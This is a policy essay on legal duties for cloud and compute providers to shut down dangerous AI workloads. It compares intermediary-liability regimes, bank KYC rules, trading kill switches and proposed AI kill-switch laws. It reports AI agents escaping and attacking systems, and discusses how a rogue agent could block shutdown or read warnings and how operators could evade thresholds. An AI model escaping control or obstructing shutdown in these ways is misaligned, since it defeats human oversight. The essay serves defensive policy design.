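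Two of the five cutoffs, Fable and Nayara, were reversed within three weeks. This is weak evidence of how often providers make mistakes, because these are famous disputes, and cloud companies routinely close accounts over fraud or unpaid bills without public attention. No court ordered either reversal. Anthropic negotiated an end to the Fable cutoff, and Microsoft restored Nayara's service after Nayara sued.

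Most customers in these cases also looked for another supplier. Parler found a new host, Nayara turned to an Indian email company, and the International Criminal Court reportedly decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German-backed alternative. The Israeli unit moved fastest. The Guardian reported that it had transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the newspaper's investigation, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. The weights of a large AI model take up a few terabytes at most, so a customer who expected a shutdown could copy them elsewhere in hours.

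## How do intermediaries behave when they are liable for what customers do?

A provider deciding whether to suspend a customer, as Microsoft did with Nayara Energy, risks a loss if it cuts off an innocent customer and punishment by the authorities if it keeps serving a guilty one. The penalties in the AI bills are mostly for serving guilty customers.

Intermediaries are businesses, such as websites, internet providers and banks, that carry, host or process other people's communications and transactions. For decades they have worked under laws that can make them liable for what their customers do. Their experience shows when such laws lead to over-compliance, which means cutting off or removing more than the law requires in order to avoid liability.

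### Three liability rules for online services

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and separately protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. A website can therefore usually keep or delete a post without legal risk, and it decides for commercial reasons. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property.

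Copyright has its own rule, section 512, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A host or search engine keeps its immunity if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner sends a valid notice. It can refuse and risk being sued, and Karaganis and Urban write that services weigh notices according to their own review and tolerance for risk. Services must also have a policy for dealing with repeat infringers. If the user sends a counter-notice, the service restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the copyright owner sues. A service that follows this procedure is not liable to the user for a mistaken removal made in good faith.

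The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, also makes immunity conditional. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act promptly to keep its immunity. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor users. A host that removes content or suspends an account must give its reasons, and larger online platforms must also offer a free complaints process and cooperate with independent dispute bodies.

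Cloud companies count as hosts under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they must give customers reasons for cutting off service. But the Act's appeal rules apply only to services that spread content to the public. A European business that lost access to its rented chips would usually have to rely on its contract to challenge the decision.

### A threshold for cutting a customer off

A simple model shows how these rules affect a provider's decisions. Suppose a provider believes there is a probability *p* that a customer is running something dangerous. If it cuts off an innocent customer, it loses *L* in damages, refunds and future business. If it keeps serving a dangerous one, it pays a penalty *F*.

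Cutting the customer off costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and keeping the customer costs *p* × *F*. The provider does better by cutting the customer off when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *F*).

With *F* at $20 million, the threshold depends heavily on how much the customer is worth to the provider:

| Provider's loss from a wrongful cut-off (*L*) | Chance of danger at which it cuts the customer off |
|---|---|
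| $20,000 | 0.1% |
| $200,000 | 1% |
| $5 million | 20% |
| $20 million | 50% |

A provider would drop a customer worth $200,000 even if 98 out of 100 such suspicions were false, but it would keep serving a customer worth $20 million until the danger was 50% likely.

Lawmakers can change the threshold without changing the penalty. If $180,000 of the $200,000 loss consisted of damages, immunity for good-faith mistakes would reduce the loss to $20,000 and the threshold to 0.1%. If the provider instead had to compensate customers for their full losses, and this raised *L* to $5 million, the threshold would rise to 20%. Compensation from public funds would help the customer but would not change the provider's threshold.

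The same formula applies to a suspicious shutdown order, with *p* as the chance that the order is genuine. If ignoring a genuine order brings a $20 million fine and shutting down costs $200,000, staff would do better to obey even an order they thought was 95% likely to be forged.

A low threshold can be justified. The best threshold for society depends on everybody's losses, not just the provider's. If a wrongful cut-off costs the customer $5 million and an attack would cause $1 billion in harm, the provider should cut off service once the chance of an attack exceeds 0.5%. The provider in the 1% row would be slightly too reluctant to act. Providers over-comply when the penalty is large compared with the harm that a cut-off prevents, or when the customer bears losses that the provider does not.

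Providers can also check before cutting a customer off. Suppose a check costs $10,000 and settles whether there is a danger. For the customer in the 1% row, checking is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of danger is between 0.05% and 95%. A check would cost more than a $2,000 customer is worth, so the provider would cut that customer off without one. Small customers are therefore the most exposed to being cut off without a check, and larger ones would be equally exposed in an emergency that left no time for checks.

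### What happens after a copyright notice

The largest study of section 512 is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), who interviewed online services and copyright owners and examined notices by hand. Their main sample contained about 1,800 of the 108 million removal requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013, according to *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, an entry in the Copyright Evidence database of copyright research.

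TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that more than 28% of the requests were questionable. Nearly 5% targeted something other than the work the sender claimed to own. Another 24% raised concerns such as whether the copying was fair use, which US law permits. If the sample was representative, Google received about 30 million questionable requests in those six months.

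Mistakes in automated copyright notices mostly came from misidentifying the work, while mistakes in notices from smaller copyright owners more often came from a weak legal claim, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*. Better matching software would correct the first kind of mistake but not the second.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* rightly objects that the notices went mainly to Google, so the percentage does not describe all takedown requests. A bigger problem for judging over-compliance is that the percentage measures questionable notices, not wrongful removals, and Google refuses some requests. The interviews are more direct evidence. Some services told Urban and colleagues that they removed material when in doubt because they feared large damages. Since the interviews were confidential,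 outsiders cannot check how often this happened.

In 2004 Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, tested directly whether hosting companies would remove lawful material. She put a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on websites at ten companies, then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented society. Seven of the ten removed the text. The experiment, which the copyright research centre CREATe lists among studies of over-enforcement, is more than twenty years old and too small to give a reliable rate, but her method is close to what a forger of shutdown orders would try.

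### Germany's fines and America's criminal penalties

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million. Critics predicted that the networks would delete almost any post that drew a complaint.

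The networks' own reports do not support this. In the first half of 2018, Twitter acted on about 11% of the complaints it received under the law, Facebook on about a fifth and YouTube on about a quarter. These figures omit posts that the networks deleted under their own rules, which they often applied first. Germany also fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints. Even so, the networks would not have rejected most complaints if they had been removing everything to be safe.

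The law also seems to have achieved some of its aims. The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts became less hateful after it took effect. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use in an area, a modest effect.

In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, had lawyers examine deleted comments from Facebook pages and YouTube channels. In Germany, more than 98% of the deleted comments were legal, but most of these deletions probably had little to do with NetzDG. The share was also above 90% in Sweden, which had no law with comparable fines, and the researchers could not tell how many comments the networks, rather than the page owners, had deleted.

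The networks may have shown restraint partly because Germany reserved its large fines for systematic failures in handling complaints. A single wrong decision carried little risk, so the penalty in the model, *F*, was small for any one post.

The US Congress took a harsher approach with FOSTA, a 2018 law against online sex trafficking. It narrowed Section 230's immunity and made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its US personal ads section before the president signed the law. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The ads had been free, so the company gave up almost no revenue and avoided a possible criminal case. In the model, *L* was close to zero and *F* was very large, so even a slight suspicion was enough to justify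 closing the section.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime. It also found that the market had spread across other sites, many of them abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. FOSTA was only part of the cause, because the FBI had seized Backpage, the leading site for such advertisements, days before the law took effect. But Craigslist's response shows that the threat of a penalty can close a lawful service even if nobody enforces it. A shutdown duty might have a similar effect if it led providers to refuse, say, every customer that runs autonomous agents.

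### Cox v. Sony: when the provider does too little

Cox Communications, an American internet provider, had the opposite problem. Sony and other music companies sued it in 2018 over its customers' illegal downloads of more than 10,000 songs. They relied on more than 163,000 notices from MarkMonitor, a monitoring firm, and argued that Cox kept repeat offenders to preserve their subscription revenue, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). By the music companies' count, Cox cut off 32 customers for piracy over about two years and more than 600,000 for unpaid bills. The manager in charge of piracy complaints had told his team to "F the DMCA", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*.

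In 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a song. In 2024 an appeals court rejected one ground for liability but upheld another, and ordered a new trial on damages, which could have reached $1.5 billion.

The US Supreme Court reversed the remaining finding against Cox on 25 March 2026. It held that a service provider is liable for a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, since internet access has substantial lawful uses (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*).

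All the justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately. She would have kept the older test of whether a company materially contributed to the infringement, and left room for other kinds of liability, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers.

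The ruling removes most of an internet provider's reason to cut off customers over copyright notices. A provider is no longer liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing, so *F* falls almost to zero. Section 512's immunity also matters less, because providers face less liability without it.

The decision interprets copyright law, so it does not settle whether a cloud company that ignored warnings about a dangerous AI agent would be liable for negligence to the agent's victims. A court could still apply the same reasoning, since renting out chips also has substantial lawful uses. Anyone who wants compute providers to act on warnings would therefore be unwise to count on lawsuits and would probably need a statute.

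### Banks and the origin of know-your-customer rules

Banks have worked under such a statute for more than 50 years. Know-your-customer rules require a business to check who a customer is and what the service is for. American banks must also identify the people who ultimately own a corporate customer, watch for unusual activity and report suspicions to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that regulators did not enforce the early bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then brought a sharp increase in reports, but also more evasion. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their deposits into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring.

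Reporting has grown greatly since then. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Egan and Heim put the cost of financial crime compliance in the United States at $40.7 billion in 2022, and note that FinCEN's 2024 budget funded about 350 staff. That is around 13,000 reports a year for each employee.

The law encourages banks to file many reports of suspicious activity. It protects them from lawsuits over the reports and forbids them to tell the customer, so an unnecessary report takes little more than staff time, while a missed one can bring a large fine. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that excessive fines can make reporting less useful, because banks that report everything no longer tell investigators which cases matter.

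How much of the reporting is wasted is disputed. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by an industry group, the Bank Policy Institute, the median bank that kept track said investigators had followed up on 4% of its reports. That figure understates how much the reports are used, because police can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A Government Accountability Office survey found that more than 70% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These findings can both be true if investigators search the database often but need few of the reports in it.

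Banks have also dropped whole classes of customer, a practice called de-risking. Money transfer companies, which migrants use to send wages home, are the best-known case. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of those that responded said they could no longer get banking services. In February 2015, after a regulator had criticised its controls, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of the companies that handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, although the families that depended on those payments had done nothing to arouse suspicion.

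The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason for de-risking. This fits the model, because a small money transfer company brings a bank little revenue and costs a lot to check. A bank has reason to drop such companies if checking them costs more than they are worth, even if it doesn't believe that most of them launder money.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

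Egan and Heim proposed to adapt the banks' rules to compute providers. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold of total computation, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023.
2. Providers count each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.
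3. Before a customer crosses it, the provider verifies the company, its directors and its owners, and asks what the computing power is for.
4. The provider reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile, such as those with strong links to a country of concern.
5. The government can direct the provider to pause or end service to a customer that breaks the rules.

The last step is a shutdown order, but it punishes a breach of the scheme and does not require an emergency. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would also lose access.

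Structuring could reappear if a developer split a training run among several providers or shell companies. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists, using techniques that reveal only the names they have in common, but American competition law might restrict this. Their scheme also largely excludes inference, so it would miss a stolen model running on a few hundred chips, as California's threshold would have.

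In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, with exemptions for companies that followed approved security practices. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

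The Commerce Secretary could have prohibited or restricted accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or for customers in a whole country if many people there used American cloud services for attacks. In the second case, the government itself would have been cutting off a class of customers.

Companies that commented on an earlier outline said capable attackers would evade identity checks and honest foreign customers might leave. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the proposal's aim but argued that its flaws would make it ineffective. Others warned that the checks would drive good-faith AI developers to providers outside the United States, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

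The proposal has not become law. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy. In 2026, a contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* was still calling for such a regime. The reporting of AI training rested on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The identity checks rest on an order Trump issued in 2021.

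Washington has since taken a different route with an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk future export restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

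"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a far smaller quantity than California's SB 1047 would have covered. The rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, which a provider can find out, rather than on what the customer is doing, which it often can't. Like the banks' treatment of money transfer companies, it sorts customers by type. A data centre with a few such customers may well drop them to avoid applying for a licence.

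Banks must report their suspicions, but American cloud companies generally may not voluntarily disclose customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. The law makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The proposed Cloud Security Act would also let companies voluntarily report customers associated with US adversaries. Without such permission, a worried provider can safely close an account but may hesitate to say why, and the customer can move to another provider that has had no warning.

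### How compute differs from speech

Compute providers have far fewer large customers than social networks have users, so over-compliance is less of a risk for the largest customers. Egan and Heim point out that orders big enough for frontier training usually involve negotiations with a sales team. A provider would hesitate before cutting off a developer that pays hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it can call the developer first. The Cox case suggests that a provider might even wait too long, since Cox protected subscriptions worth much less.

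Accurate decisions are harder when a provider can see less of what its customers are doing. A reviewer can read a disputed post, but a compute provider normally sees only chip-hours, power use and traffic. Studying these for longer may barely change its estimate of the danger, so the $10,000 check in the model may not be available at any price. The provider would then rely on outside warnings, as hosts rely on copyright notices, and errors in those warnings would carry over into its decisions.

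Wrongly closing a cloud account can also do more harm than wrongly deleting a post, because it can take down a whole business. The provider may lose only a few months' rent. If providers faced heavy penalties for customers' misuse and had full immunity for mistaken closures, they would cut off a start-up renting a few dozen chips on the slightest suspicion.

Most customers of that size are harmless, but a criminal running a stolen model might well look like one of them. Providers know the least about these customers and lose the least by dropping them.

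## How could a shutdown duty be designed to limit the harm?

How often a shutdown duty would harm innocent customers depends on details that most of the proposals leave open, such as who can order a shutdown and how much one order can stop. Financial regulators have had to settle similar details because trading programs can also run out of control.

### Stopping a runaway trading program

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, nearly bankrupted itself in 45 minutes. It had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-sending servers. Obsolete code on the eighth kept sending orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. Compliance Week reports that Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm first put its loss at $440 million, but the SEC, the US markets regulator, later put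 it at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight could have stopped sooner. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails about an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to the system that sent orders, so trading did not stop automatically when Knight passed its own limits. Orders continued while staff looked for the fault, and staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

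The US market access rule of 2010 already required brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. Knight paid $12 million in October 2013 to settle the first case under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule*. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* reports that the chief executive's annual certificate had not confirmed that Knight's controls complied. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the SEC had given no formal guidance on the rule, so other firms had to learn from the Knight case what the SEC expected.

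EU law is more specific. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the British copy of the EU rule, requires a trading firm to be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. A companion rule, reproduced by Britain's FCA, requires exchanges to limit how many orders a member can send each second. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders, and to suspend a member on their own initiative or at the regulator's request.

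Neither rule specifies what equipment to use. ESMA, the EU markets regulator, told firms in 2017 that they did not need a single button for everything. Trading Technologies' *Trading Kill Switch MiFID II* describes one commercial version, in which an administrator can disable trading for a whole company, one user or one account.

There is little evidence that these rules work, because averted disasters rarely make the news. The Knight case shows what a missing control can cost. A better test came in May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the trader cancelled the rest after the bank had sold $1.4 billion. The controls prevented most of the damage, but British regulators still fined Citigroup about £62 million for weaknesses in them.

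A shutdown duty is also easier to apply in finance. A faulty trading program usually shows up in numbers the firm already tracks, such as the size of its holdings, so a computer can enforce a limit. Orders go to a modest number of exchanges, which know who sent them. Cancelling an unfilled order does little harm to bystanders, although trades already made generally stand. A compute provider has no comparable number to track, and stopping the wrong machines can close a business. Trading firms also have a strong motive to stop, because they are usually losing their own money.

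### Who gives the order, and who carries it out?

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They wrote amid public pressure to act, and cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

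Colgan and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism, that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both criticisms apply to the AI Kill Switch Act. It names the official who decides but defines a covered incident so loosely that a minor lapse could qualify, and it includes no procedure for getting an order to a company's engineers.

There is a good case for letting only the provider's staff operate the controls, as CALEA does with wiretaps, because they know the systems and can notice when an order names the wrong customer. But an operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. Sobel's clause, published by UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have let ministers carry out a shutdown themselves, but only where they suspected a breach of the preparation rules. It might not have covered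 an operator that had prepared properly and then lost control to an intruder.

Direct government control makes more sense where the government is the customer. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the US government should itself be able to stop mission-critical AI, freeze an approved version or return to an earlier one. Extending that control to every private account would create a single point from which an intruder could stop them all. The exchanges' arrangement is safer because a regulator can request a suspension but the exchange carries it out.

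Requiring more than one official to approve an order can make credential theft less dangerous and approval easier to get quickly. Suppose one official holds the credential for giving orders, has a 1% chance each year of having it stolen, and answers a call within ten minutes 90% of the time. If the law instead required approval from any two of five such officials, a thief would need two credentials, and the chance of two being stolen in a year would be about 0.1%. At least two of the five would answer within ten minutes more than 99.9% of the time.

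These invented figures assume that the five officials' credentials and habits are independent. One break-in at a shared agency network could expose all five, which is a reason to spread them across agencies. A second approver also wouldn't help if both approvers believed the same false evidence.

The provider also has to check that the order is genuine, for example by calling back on a number agreed in advance. A law could guarantee it a few minutes to do so without penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would allow fines only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to weigh a company's good-faith efforts. Those provisions reduce the pressure to obey a forged order, but an engineer on a night shift may still obey one for fear of the fine.

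### What should an order stop?

Cloud companies would do best to use the controls they already have, which their staff operate every day, because each additional mechanism is something else for attackers to exploit. But an agent or intruder that has taken over a company's ordinary administration system could also block a shutdown. A separate emergency login, kept offline, would address that without adding another shutdown mechanism. A data centre landlord has fewer controls, but it can train staff to switch off a tenant's racks by hand instead of installing a remote switch for the building.

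Graduated controls for AI agents are already on sale. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Starting with a mild step limits the harm from a false alarm but leaves a dangerous system running. For example, a 90% slowdown of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have allowed about 400 actions a day. Each extra setting also needs testing and gives tired staff another decision they could get wrong.

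The same trade-off arises in deciding whether to stop a workload, a customer or a whole site. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to ask where an incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. The answer to the last question affects the others, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates.

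Suppose that closing a site would cost its other tenants $50 million, while stopping one customer would cost $1 million and has an 80% chance of ending the attack. Staff need ten minutes to learn whether it worked, and if it failed they close the site. With harm of *H* million dollars a minute, trying the narrow stop first costs on average

1 + 0.2 × (10*H* + 50) = 11 + 2*H*.

That is less than $50 million if the harm is below $19.5 million a minute, nearly twice the rate at which Knight lost money. If verification takes an hour, the limit drops to $3.25 million a minute. Quick verification therefore makes narrow orders defensible in much worse emergencies.

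For most providers, the natural unit to shut down is the customer account, because they can identify it without inspecting what the customer is running. Stopping a single workload would be more precise, but only if customers had labelled their workloads honestly beforehand. Closing a whole site makes sense mainly when the operator's own systems are compromised or when nobody can tell which machines are involved.

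Hospitals and other essential users should have some protection, given how many hospital services went down in the CrowdStrike failure, but a flat exemption would be a mistake. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent has broken into hospital systems, so an exempt account could be the one that needs to be shut down. Criminals would also try to obtain or hijack exempt accounts. Providers may not know which users are essential, since a hospital's booking system may run under a software company's account.

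Lawmakers could require essential users to register and keep a tested backup, and require providers to restore those users' service first. A warning before a site-wide stop would help hospitals switch to their backups safely, but an AI agent running in a hospital's systems could also read the warning.

### Drills, records, courts and expiry

Regular drills have the best supporting evidence. CALEA left many carriers with wiretap software that they had never trained their staff to use, and Knight's staff made their crisis worse by guessing. A drill can itself cause an outage, so providers would have to practise mostly on dummy accounts, which would not reproduce the overload that can follow a mass restart. Frequent drills also help forgers, because staff may obey a strange order more readily if they think it is a drill.

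Good records make misuse easier to detect, provided someone outside the agency giving the orders holds a copy. Public reports let journalists and opposition politicians notice a pattern of abuse, but a report published while copies of the system are still running could show a criminal how investigators found it. One compromise is to publish each order's date, legal ground and size within days, and the evidence later. Sobel's clause would also have required a report to Parliament every six months on what might cause AI emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom of information laws.

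Court approval in advance would be the best protection against political misuse, but also the slowest. Approval soon afterwards is a workable substitute if the order lapses unless a judge confirms it within, say, 48 hours, because the government, not the company, then has to go to court. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives an order can use the bill's appeal procedure. The company's customers, such as the software maker that sued over the Fable order, would have to find another way to challenge it. Even with automatic review, a judge who hears only the government's evidence at short notice will probably defer to it.

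Compensation for shutdowns would make officials consider the cost of an order before giving it, and would help bystanders. But an official worried about the bill might hesitate in a real emergency. Paying from a central fund instead of the agency's budget would reduce that hesitation, though it would also give the official less reason to consider the cost. The customer whose system caused the emergency has a much weaker claim to compensation than the other tenants in the building.

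A shutdown order can be set to expire, and so can the law behind it. A short time limit on an order stops officials from leaving a mistake in place, but India's repeated renewals show how easily they can get around it. Renewal could require fresh evidence and a different decision-maker. Sobel's clause had a related defect, because its conditions for reopening a data centre made no exception for a shutdown ordered by mistake.

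An expiry date for the law would force legislators to examine how officials had used it. But providers may invest little in a duty that could end in five years.

### Would these safeguards make the power too slow?

Supporters of a shutdown duty can object that an emergency power is useless if approvals delay it. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

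The longer a safeguard delays a shutdown, the further an attack can go. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, a ten-minute check on an order would have allowed about 27 more actions, and a 48-hour wait for a judge about 7,800, more than two-fifths of the whole attack. Delay therefore rules out advance court approval in most emergencies, but it is only a weak objection to call-backs, second approvers or later review. Detection at OpenAI took weeks, so a check lasting minutes would add little to the overall delay.

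In September, OpenAI described a goal of fully automatic shutdown to 31 members of Congress, according to Goryachev's *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026). Automatic shutdown would remove even those 30 minutes. It works in finance because the limits are numerical. For AI, an attacker who knew the trigger could imitate the danger signal and make the safety system cause the outage. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, writing as lawyers and technologists, go further in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Their headline overstates the danger from controls that cloud companies already operate, but it would be much closer to the truth for an automatic mechanism connecting many providers.

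### The case for voluntary standards

Even without a law requiring it, some companies already write provisions resembling kill switches into their contracts with AI vendors, TechTarget reports. Voluntary arrangements have advantages over a mandate: they give officials no power to abuse, they let providers choose different designs that do not share a flaw, and they do not depend on Congress, where most AI bills fail.

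But a contract protects the customer who negotiated it and does little for the strangers whom the customer's agent attacks. A criminal renting chips will not ask for a stop clause. Knight had strong commercial reasons to install a working stop and had not done so. Lieu and Moran argued that a duty is needed because no law currently guarantees that companies can shut their systems down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

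A law could also set the result and leave the method to industry, as the EU trading rule does. It might require a provider to be able to stop any named customer within 15 minutes at any hour, and to prove it in an unannounced yearly test. That would keep much of the variety that supporters of voluntary standards value. The test would be essential because CALEA let carriers meet its formal requirements with poorly protected equipment.

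### How the British and American texts compare

The British column covers Sobel's original clause, before peers revised it.

| Design choice | British clause | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider carries out the stop | Yes, unless ministers suspect a breach of the preparation rules | Yes |
| Existing controls can count | Probably; operators must possess or install the equipment | Yes |
| Graduated measures | No | Partly; the Secretary must consider them |
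| Narrow targets | Partly; one AI system or a whole data centre | Yes; down to one account or pattern of use |
| Checking that orders are genuine | Partly; a secure channel | No |
| More than one approver | No | Partly; the Secretary must consult two other officials but does not need their consent |
| Protection for essential users | No | Partly; the Secretary must consider disruption and backups |
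| Drills | Yes | No |
| Public record | Yes; a report within seven days | Partly; a report to Congress with no deadline |
| Prompt court review | Partly; only where ministers act directly | Partly; the company must ask, and the order stays in force |
| Compensation | Partly; only where ministers act directly | No |
| Expiry of orders or of the power | No | No |

The British clause is better on preparation and openness, while the American bill is better at limiting what an order stops. A legislature could combine these strengths without contradiction. The American bill has the more serious gap because it omits drills and authentication, which companies would have to add themselves before an order could work safely. Neither text makes orders expire automatically, so a mistaken order could outlast the emergency that prompted it.

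### Conflicts that remain

Some of these choices conflict however carefully lawmakers draft the text. The clearest conflict is between speed and review. If an order takes effect before a judge sees it, somebody can misuse it at least until the judge rules, and a faster ruling leaves the judge with less evidence. Lawmakers can choose how many hours an order may run without review, but they must allow some if the power is to stop a fast attack.

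Targeting a shutdown precisely conflicts with customers' privacy. A trading firm can trace every order to an algorithm because it owns the systems. A compute provider could do the same only by inspecting customers' work or requiring them to declare it, and the customers most worth stopping would declare something harmless. Confidential computing may eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest, but even honest customers would have to agree to use it, and providers would have to decide how to treat those who refused.

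A shutdown capability that works well is also easier to misuse. Drills, fast channels and precise targeting would help a thief with valid credentials as much as an official, and would make it easier for governments to use the power in lesser emergencies, as Indian officials did with local internet shutdowns. Making the capability harder to use would discourage governments from doing this, but it would make the provider slower to stop an agent that was attacking a hospital.

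Publishing the criteria for a shutdown order lets citizens judge whether officials have followed them, but it also helps the operator of a dangerous system stay just below the threshold. If the government keeps the criteria secret, as the US government has done with its procedure for cutting off mobile phones, outsiders cannot tell a justified order from an abusive one.
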